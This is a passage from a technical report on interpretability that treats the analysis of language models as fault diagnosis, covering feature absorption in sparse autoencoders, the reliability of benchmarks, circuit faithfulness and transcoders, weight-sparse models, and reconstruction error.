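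If the similarity was below 0.7, they classed the latent as novel and added it to the smaller SAE. This usually reduced the reconstruction error, because the smaller SAE had been missing some information. If the similarity was higher, adding the latent usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. In that case they swapped the similar latents in the smaller SAE for their counterparts from the larger one. With additions and swaps they could turn the smaller SAE into the larger one, and both reduced the error on average.

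Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 were novel, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller SAE had nothing similar. The larger SAE was also incomplete, since the error kept falling with every doubling of the number of latents, from 2.72 with 768 to 1.14 with 98,304. A diagnosis that uses any of these dictionaries can therefore miss a fault.

Enlarging the dictionary can make an SAE learn combinations of features instead of the individual features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and would use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and would use only one for a blue square. Because training rewards sparsity, it favours the nine combinations even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

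To see whether real latents were combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. It learned to rewrite each latent as a sum of about four "meta-latents", drawn from a set of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

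This is good evidence that latents need not be atomic, but weaker evidence about what the atoms are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. It is also an SAE, so its training favours sparse solutions in the same way. The parts it finds in the latent for the Android operating system include Californian cities, which may reflect where phone companies have their offices more than any step in the network's computation.

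The choice between six latents and nine changes the diagnosis. Suppose the network sometimes fails to register a shape.

| What the network misses | Abnormal latents in the dictionary of six | Abnormal latents in the dictionary of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of every colour | "square" | "red square", "green square", "blue square" |
| Blue squares only | "square", but only on blue inputs | "blue square" |

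With six latents, the first fault is a single failure and the second looks like an intermittent one. Hamscher and Davis treated apparent intermittency as a warning that the true fault lies outside the model. With nine latents, the second fault is simple and the first looks like three simultaneous failures. A preference for fewer faults therefore works only if the dictionary makes the same distinctions as the network, and the researcher was hoping to learn those distinctions from the SAE.

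### A general latent with exceptions

A larger dictionary can merge things that should be separate, as in the colour example, but it can also divide a general feature into special cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that respond to the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. In one SAE they found two latents for words beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower case. This is feature splitting, and it does little harm to a diagnosis, because a researcher can see both latents and treat them as a pair.

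Feature absorption is harder to notice. The word "short" starts with S, so suppose its activation is s + w, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and w is the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. A dictionary with separate latents for s and w reconstructs this exactly, using two latents with value 1. Another dictionary, whose latent for s is inactive on "short", reconstructs it exactly with a single latent of value 1.41 that points along s + w. The L1 penalty is 2 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so training favours the second dictionary. The latent for "short" has absorbed the general feature, and the latent for "starts with S" now has an exception that isn't in its label.

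Chanin and colleagues induced absorption in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature occurred only when another did, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features.

The same thing happened in an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its latent 6510 was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Another latent, 1085, was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as 6510's was, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about the same amount. Ablating 1085 affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter much more than ablating any other latent did. This effect was no longer significant when the "starts with S" part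 of 1085's direction was removed first, so that part carried the first-letter information.

A diagnosis would treat this as a fault. Suppose that, under the system description, a normal latent 6510 is active on every word that starts with S. If the input is "short" and the latent is zero, this contradicts the assumption that 6510 is normal. {6510} is then a conflict set by itself, and every diagnosis has to include it, even though the network identifies the letter correctly. The office rule for light switches went wrong in the same way. If the network did get the letter wrong because an attention head in a later layer failed to pass it on, the diagnosis would still include 6510.

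One could repair the norm by adding "unless latent 1085 is active". But any word might have its own latent that has absorbed the letter, and the researcher would need to find them all. A fault that keeps 1085 at zero also removes both the word and its first letter, so the two latents are not separable. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent is only weakened.

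### Wires without gates

Each latent in an SAE takes a value of zero or more, and all the latents get their values from the same kind of rule. In that respect they look as well typed as neurons. But a neuron's rule is part of the network's own computation, whereas the network runs the same way without the encoder. The encoder's rule only gives a latent's value for a given activation. It doesn't describe how earlier layers produced that activation or how later layers will use it.

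A latent is therefore more like a labelled wire in the full adder than one of its gates. Suppose an SAE at layer 15 has a latent for Texas, and it is zero when the question is about the state containing Dallas. That value is wrong, but the fault could be anywhere upstream. Tracing it would require a rule such as "if the Dallas latent at layer 10 is active and the layers between are normal, the Texas latent is active". Neither the SAE at layer 15 nor a second one trained at layer 10 contains such a rule. In Reiter's terms, the SAE gives the researcher better observations but adds no components with laws of their own.

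Ablating single latents can fill part of the gap. Chanin and colleagues did this for the first-letter latents, and added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that using the SAE would not itself change the output. But ablation measures effects on particular prompts, and a system description needs a law that also holds on others. Transcoders, which learn to imitate what an MLP layer computes, are an attempt to supply such laws.

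### Newer designs and what the benchmarks measure

Some of these problems come from the training objective, and changing it can reduce them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose latents form nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size.

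This removes much of the incentive for absorption. An ordinary SAE trained on a small model of children's stories had a latent for female words that was inactive on the name "Lily", because another latent covered it. In a nested dictionary, the general latent comes early and has to represent female words, including "Lily", in a reconstruction that can't use the "Lily" latent. At 40 active latents per token on Gemma 2 2B, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes another design for hierarchical features, based on matching pursuit, which selects directions one at a time.

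In a Matryoshka SAE, finding that a general latent is normal doesn't rule out a fault in a more specific one, which limits the use of general latents as the coarse level of a hierarchical diagnosis. The "Lily" latent, for example, is not part of the female-words latent in the way that a gate is part of a half-adder. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

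Bussmann and colleagues also reported that Matryoshka SAEs did better on standard quality measures from SAEBench, the suite that researchers commonly use to compare SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested six of the suite's evaluations in three ways. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked the scores of SAEs during training, and used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features to compare some of the scores with how well the SAEs had recovered those features.

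Two measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), did badly. TPP removes the latents associated with one category, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for the other categories still work. SCR removes the latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, and checks whether a biased classifier improves. On the artificial data, TPP at its usual setting had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality. A perfect dictionary, built from the known features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the tests removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as training went on.

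The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can recognize a property of the text from only a few latents, and this version's score for the same SAE hardly changed between seeds. But small differences between SAEs were hard to detect even with good measures. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and the variants could be distinguished with confidence on only seven of 34 scores. Four of those seven were basic measures of reconstruction.

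Bussmann and colleagues' gains on TPP and SCR are therefore weak evidence for their nested design. Their absorption result is better supported, because they also showed in a toy model with known features that the design recovers general features an ordinary SAE distorts. But Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure, and he notes that passing his tests can't prove a measure correct for real language models, because nobody knows their true features.

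*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values. A version whose decoder could move only slightly from its random start preserved the network's predictions as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better. Fully freezing the decoder or encoder reduced performance in sparse probing with five latents by only 3 to 8%. An SAE can evidently score well on these tests without having learned which directions the network uses.

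### Does the dictionary have to be unique?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, one of several possible. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Past diagnostic practice supports this view, since engineers accept either chips or gates as the components of one device. It seems unfair to demand a unique list of components from interpretability researchers when engineers can do without one.

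The comparison supports using more than one dictionary, but it depends on a known translation between two complete descriptions, which SAEs lack. The full adder's gates and half-adders come from the same design, so the diagnosis {H2} translates into "X2 or A2 or both". Both lists also predict the adder's outputs exactly. Two SAEs trained with different seeds have no such translation for the latents they don't share, and each leaves out part of the activation. When they lead to different diagnoses, the diagnoses might describe the same fault in different terms, or one of them might be wrong.

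Hu and colleagues regard SAE features as underdetermined for this reason, and suggest looking for the level of description at which an explanation stays the same. For a diagnosis, that means repeating it with several dictionaries. If the error traces to latents with nearly the same direction in SAEs trained with different seeds, the choice of dictionary has not affected the answer. If the latents differ but lie in the same small subspace, the subspace is the better candidate for the component. If a latent appears in the diagnosis with one seed and has no counterpart with the others, there is little reason to start the repair there.

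## Circuits: diagnosing with subgraphs

Sparse autoencoders don't show how activity in one part of the network leads to activity in another. A circuit is a proposed set of those connections. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a computational graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges, and defines a circuit as any subgraph with at least one path from the input to the output. The nodes can be attention heads (as in the indirect-object circuit), neurons, latents or single coordinates.

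Very many subgraphs meet this definition, so researchers use three tests to decide whether a circuit explains a behaviour.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour on its own. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure this with a score m, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form:

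faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the intact model's average score, m(C) is the score when everything outside circuit C takes its mean value, and m(∅) is the score when everything in the model takes its mean value. If the three scores are 4, 3.4 and 1, the faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.8.

A circuit is complete if it leaves out nothing that contributes to the behaviour. Marks and colleagues test this by ablating the circuit and calculating the same ratio for the rest of the model, which should be near 0. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test on the indirect-object circuit. They knocked out the same heads in the circuit and the full model, then compared how the two responded.

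A circuit is minimal if every part of it is necessary. As with Reiter's diagnoses, it need not be the smallest circuit, since a quite different one may have fewer parts.

Redundancy makes these tests hard to satisfy together. If either of two routes can produce the answer, a circuit containing only one is faithful and minimal but incomplete, because the network can still produce the answer without it. A circuit containing both routes is faithful and complete but not minimal.

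### Building circuits from features

Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at each layer, then rewrote each of these activations as a sum of latents plus the remainder the SAE didn't reconstruct. The computation stays the same, but each latent and each remainder becomes a node that one can patch.

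Patching so many nodes one at a time would take too long. Marks and colleagues instead estimated each node's effect from the gradient of the score with respect to its activation a:

effect ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean)

A single backward pass gives this estimate for every node, but they mostly used a slower, more accurate version that takes gradients at ten points between the two activations. Then they kept the nodes and edges whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

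On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Those neurons were coordinates of layer outputs, which also did badly in the comparison by Arora and colleagues. Ablating a few of the feature nodes eliminated the model's performance.

Circuits small enough for a person to read explained much less. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including nodes until 86 remained. The nodes' labels suggested a clear procedure: detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information past the end of the relative clause and promote the matching verb. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so a diagnosis limited to those nodes would omit most of what determines the verb.

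Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to repair a classifier. They had trained it to identify professions on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced test data it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Someone then read the features in the classifier's circuit and marked those irrelevant to profession. Ablating them raised accuracy to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54%, close to chance. Individual parts could be judged against a norm in this repair because a person had decided that features for gender should play no role in the answer.

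### Transcoders, which have an input side and an output side

The edges in these circuits estimate effects on particular inputs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced SAEs with transcoders to get connections that depend less on the input. A transcoder uses the same formulas as an SAE, but it takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and is trained to match the vector that the MLP writes to the residual stream. Each latent therefore reads one direction before the nonlinear step and writes another direction after it. This makes a transcoder latent more like a gate than an SAE latent is, because an SAE latent describes a single activation.

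Transcoder latents also influence one another in a simple way. Because everything written to the residual stream is summed, an earlier latent adds its value times a fixed weight to a later latent's input. The weight is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later one's encoder direction. If a "Dallas" latent has value 2 and its weight to a "Texas" latent is 0.6, it adds 1.2 to the input of "Texas". This calculation leaves out layer normalization and any influence that travels through attention heads.

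*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the circuits, since one latent can replace similar latents in each layer. The researchers trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million latents for Haiku.

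Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a "replacement model". The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues had dropped those on which the original was very confident. Even so, if the replacement model were used as a system description, its output would often differ from the network's when nothing was wrong with the network.

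Cross-layer writing can also hide steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network with a known Boolean circuit that runs in several successive steps. The transcoder replaced these with a sum of single steps that still gave the right output, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. In the Dallas example, a similar replacement would connect "Dallas" directly to "Austin" without passing through "Texas", so a fault in the Texas step could not be identified from the circuit. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but transcoders with and without cross-layer writing sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

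### A new system description for each prompt

To match the original model exactly, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They run the original model, add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and position, and fix the attention weights and the layer-normalization factors at their values from that run. For this prompt, the local model then gives the same output as the original. The input to each latent t is also an exact sum over earlier nodes s:

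input to t = Σ a_s w_s→t

Here a_s is the value of node s, and the weight w_s→t now includes paths through the fixed attention. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between tokens, active latents, errors and possible outputs. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes but loses only a fifth of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar latents by hand.

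One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some latents estimate the size of the sum, others work out its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and later latents combine the two into 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the latents for the 6. The model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the latents for the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two paths but only roughly predicted the effect of a fault in one of them.

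The fixed attention weights cause two problems for diagnosis. An attribution graph doesn't explain why a head attends where it does, so it can't represent a fault such as a name mover attending to "John" instead of "Mary". The attention weights also differ from prompt to prompt, so the connections between latents do too. Davis could compare the suspects from 21 + 19 and 1 + 19 because the same wires joined the same slices in both sums. Attribution graphs for two prompts describe differently connected systems, so a researcher can't simply keep the suspects that appear in both.

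The direct weight between two latents, ignoring attention, is the same for every prompt. But millions of latents share the residual stream's dimensions, so many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. Weighting the connections by how often the two latents are active together gave a more sensible list, but it also ranked some connections with tiny weights highly.

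Discarding the interference is risky for diagnosis because a connection that does nothing on ordinary text could matter on an unusual input that activates both latents, and one might expect faults on unusual inputs.

### Many circuits for the same behaviour

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the standard tests pick out a single circuit, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or. They ran each of its subgraphs with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right output every time.

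They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when neither of its inputs is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. If we count any value above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only values above 1.5, it is an AND gate. Both readings are consistent with everything the neuron does. But if the neuron ever returned 1 when both inputs were on, that would be abnormal only under the AND reading. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent readings each.

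The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, with a significant decline up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which performs many tasks, has less freedom in how it does each one. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers.

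Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They treated heads and MLPs as nodes and searched for sets of edges that could perform a task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one such circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for using the same edges. On the indirect-object task, they obtained circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time and shared only 96 edges. They call this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46 edges. For eight other tasks, pairs of circuits shared only 5% to 11% of their combined edges.

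They explain this with a counting argument. The score for the right name is approximately a sum of contributions from many edges, and the model answers correctly as long as the sum exceeds a margin. The number of sets of edges grows exponentially with the number of edges, so many different sets will reach nearly the same sum.

Other results in the paper suggest more agreement. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits for the indirect-object task averaged 987 edges, and 20 edges appeared in every circuit. That is a small fraction, but 20 random selections of 987 edges would almost certainly have none in common.

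How much the circuits overlapped also depended on what the search required. Chen and colleagues used the Edge Pruning method to search for circuits that chose the right name, and the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined edges. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the figure rose to 34%. So the circuits differ partly because choosing between two names is an easy test to pass.

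### When a circuit acts like a conflict set

The comparison in this section is this report's own. Suppose a circuit has two parts, a and b, and a researcher has labelled each with its job. The labels imply that the network will answer "Rome" if both parts do their jobs. If it answers "Paris", a and b apparently can't both be normal, so {a, b} resembles a conflict set.

With only the circuit {a, b}, the diagnoses are {a} and {b}. If {b, c} is also sufficient for "Rome", it gives another conflict set, and the minimal hitting sets become {b} and {a, c}. This rules out {a} as a diagnosis, because if a alone failed, b and c would still produce "Rome". Finding several circuits for one behaviour can therefore help, since each new one may rule out a diagnosis. A researcher who stops after finding one circuit may blame a part whose failure alone would have made no difference.

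The correct answer, "Rome", has to come from the labels, because a faithful circuit reproduces the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Running the circuit alone on the failed prompt can still help locate the fault. If the circuit answers "Rome", something outside it is probably interfering, but if it repeats the wrong answer, "Paris", the fault is more likely to be inside.

The comparison fails because conflict sets and circuits involve different assumptions about the other parts. A conflict set requires no assumptions about the components outside it, so the contradiction must hold however they behave. This is why the full adder's conflict set for the carry could leave out A1. But researchers measure a circuit's sufficiency with the rest of the network fixed at zero, at its mean or at values from another prompt.

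Suppose the network answers "Rome" when the contributions to its score add up to more than 1. Parts a and b each contribute 1, and part d normally contributes about 0. With d fixed at its mean, the circuit {a, b} scores 2 and passes the test. On the prompt where the network fails, d contributes −3, so the total is −1 and the network answers "Paris", although a and b are both working normally. The true conflict set is {a, b, d}, and using {a, b} instead would lead us to blame a or b, which both work.

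In a transformer, every head and MLP can write to the residual stream. If a faulty component could write anything, the only conflict set would contain every component, and each component would be a diagnosis by itself. The diagnosis can be more specific only if the system description limits what a faulty component can write. For example, if d can never contribute less than −0.5, the total stays above 1 as long as a and b work, so {a, b} becomes a conflict set.

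An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how different the two assumptions can be. They reduced the indirect-object task to a circuit of three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head, then to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. They then removed only those three edges from the full model.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
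|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

If this chain were the model's usual route to the answer, breaking it in one place should do as much harm as breaking it in two. The edges must therefore affect the full model in other ways. The head in the chain is one of the two negative name movers, which normally lower a name's score. With nothing feeding its queries and keys, it presumably attends to every position equally, so it lowers the repeated name's score more than the other name's. That would usually select the right name, but by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues found in the intact model.

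Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that ablation can produce circuits for tasks the model was never meant to perform. He pruned a small model trained on simple stories until it predicted "is" after men's names and "when" after women's names. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary choice between "he" and "she". Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to men's names in the original model and to women's names in the pruned one, so a label based on the pruned model would be wrong for the original.

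A commenter on Drori's post explains that anyone who can choose which nodes to ablate in a large graph can find combinations whose effects cancel. The commenter recommends instead ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to make the circuit fail. This would bring sufficiency closer to what a conflict set requires. The commenter would also limit the adversary, which could otherwise exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit. These limits would serve the same purpose as the bound on d.

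### Networks trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a network whose parts have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a set standard when every other node was fixed at its mean activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. Ablating the smaller circuits severely damaged performance.

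The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the detector's output to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. It is clear what each of these parts should do. A researcher can also list what else might disturb them, because the two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit. Some circuits have many more connections. The main channels of a circuit for closing nested lists had 283, and minor parts added 1,217.

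The nested-list circuit, however, let the researchers predict a failure. The model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A long list dilutes this average, so the researchers expected the model to treat a long nested list as flat and close it with one bracket instead of two. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. As with the indirect-object sentences that repeat both names, the fault is in the algorithm, which in this case averages the signal when it should count brackets.

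Drori repeated the comparison of circuit sizes on three tasks in English. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but only some did on the third. He also pruned one model 100 times with different random seeds, using sentences about a man and a woman in which the model had to choose "him" or "her". Of the 77 circuits that met the standard, many failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those sentences. These circuits apparently used a shortcut, choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. His main results come from setting pruned nodes to zero, and he suspects that setting them to their means, as the OpenAI researchers did, may give larger but more faithful circuits.

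In sparse models, the components of a circuit may be even smaller than neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparsity makes the models less capable, and they need much more computation. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and predictions better, but the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of similar ability. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the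 most capable models, and suggest aiming for the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes scale and cost as remaining obstacles.

To apply the method to an existing dense model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A similar test on the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. A fault found in the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if both compute the answer in the same way and the bridges translate the relevant part correctly.

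## What is lost when features reconstruct activations imperfectly

A circuit built from sparse-autoencoder or transcoder latents describes the network only as well as those latents reconstruct its activations. For a single activation x,

x = x̂ + e,

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and e is the reconstruction error. The equation is always exact, because e is simply whatever x̂ leaves out. But latents describe only x̂, so a diagnosis that names latents can't name anything in e. How much that matters depends on what e contains and how later layers respond to it.

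### Three ways to measure the gap

The most common measure is the share of variance explained:

1 − E‖e‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is an average over many tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

Two other measures come from running the network with x̂ in place of x. Loss recovered compares three values of the network's prediction loss: L for the intact network, L_SAE with the reconstruction and L₀ with the activation set to zero.

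loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

The prediction loss depends only on the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the intact network completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" at 60%, "Italy" at 39% and "Paris" at 1%. With the reconstruction, "Rome" stays at 60%, but "Italy" and "Paris" change places. If the text continues with "Rome", the loss is the same and the loss recovered is 100%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence would detect the change, because it compares the whole distribution p of the intact network with the new distribution q:

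KL = Σ p log(p / q), summed over the vocabulary

In this example it is about 1.4, where 0 would mean no change.

Loss recovered is also misleadingly high when the activation is the whole residual stream, because setting the stream to zero ruins the predictions and almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on one layer of GPT-4's residual stream. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues consider this comparison more natural than loss recovered. The result suggests that the reconstruction error contained much of what GPT-4 had gained from the other 90% of its training.

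Researchers still use the older measures. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered and a relative error, ‖e‖ / ‖x‖. This error is a ratio of lengths, not squared lengths, so a value of 0.32 means only about 10% of the variance is unexplained if the mean activation is zero.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a researcher's experiment log, argues against accepting an SAE based on variance explained alone. In the middle layers it examines, with sparsity fixed, the SAEs explained more variance as scale increased, but their reconstructions preserved the network's behaviour less well. The log attributes this to growing activation variance. If that variance doubles and the error stays the same size, the unexplained share halves even though the SAE has not improved. The author does not present this as a scaling law.

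### Room for a fault inside the error

Suppose an activation has length 10, measured from the mean activation, and the SAE leaves 10% of its variance unexplained. The squared length of the error is then 10% of 100, or 10, so the error has length about 3.2. An abnormal signal of length 2 could lie entirely inside that error, and the latents would then have the same values whether or not the fault was present.

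A rare fault would also barely change the SAE's score. If the signal appears on one token in 1,000 and missing it adds 4 to the squared error there, the average error rises from 10 to 10.004, and the variance explained falls from 90% to 89.996%. SAE training minimizes the same kind of average, so learning a latent for such a signal barely reduces the loss. A dictionary is therefore most likely to omit features that matter only on unusual inputs.

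The length of the error does not determine its effect. A later neuron that reads the stream along a direction w of length one receives

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e.

The error contributes nothing if w is at right angles to e, but if w points along e, it contributes 3.2, which may be enough to switch the neuron on.

Researchers sometimes check instead whether they can still read a property of the text from x̂. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs to pass this kind of check, using readouts fitted separately to the original activations and to the reconstructions. According to the paper, passing does not show that the model's later layers could use the reconstruction, because their weights stay fixed. A researcher might therefore find evidence of a fault in x̂ even though the network would no longer make the mistake when running on x̂.

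### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that e has a good deal of structure, so a diagnosis can't treat it as random measurement error. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They used 150,000 of these activations to fit the matrix B that best predicted the error from the activation x, so that e ≈ Bx, and tested it on the rest.

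The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with a linear function of x explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Errors from a small SAE also predicted which tokens a larger one would reconstruct badly. Enlarging the dictionary therefore doesn't improve reconstruction equally across tokens, and a diagnosis on one of the difficult tokens may remain poor even with a much bigger SAE.

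The linearly predictable part of the error probably includes features that the SAE has not yet learned, since it shrank as dictionaries grew. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across SAEs of different sizes with the same number of active latents, and shrank a little in some other layers. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and a language model explained its latents less well. Both parts increased the network's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part also affects the network's predictions.

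Gao and colleagues had found signs of such a limit in SAEs for GPT-4. They fitted a formula to the unexplained variance, with one term that shrinks as the number of latents grows and another that does not:

floor = e^(−1.32) × k^(−0.085)

Here e is the mathematical constant and k is the number of active latents per token. The floor is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and about 18% with 128, no matter how large the dictionary is. These values extrapolate beyond any SAEs that have been trained. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress.

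Early evidence also suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, the increase was roughly two to four times as large. Two later studies found no such gap when they instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space lies mostly along dimensions in which real activations vary little, and changes there may have little effect on the network's output.

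The later result makes SAE errors seem less strange, but they still aren't safe to ignore. They apparently change the activation in directions the network responds to, much as a change of input would.

### Error nodes in feature circuits

Feature circuits and attribution graphs both keep the reconstruction error as a separate node. In an attribution graph, this node is a constant copied from the original run, so it can influence later nodes, but the graph doesn't show what influences it.

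Adding up the inputs to each node shows how much a graph depends on its error nodes. If a latent receives 4 from earlier latents and 1 from error nodes, a fifth of its input is unexplained. The unexplained share grows along a path, so if every latent on the path gets a fifth of its input from errors, tracing back three steps explains only 0.8³, or about half, of the value at the end. This calculation assumes that all contributions are positive. When large positive and negative contributions cancel, a small total can hide a large role for the errors.

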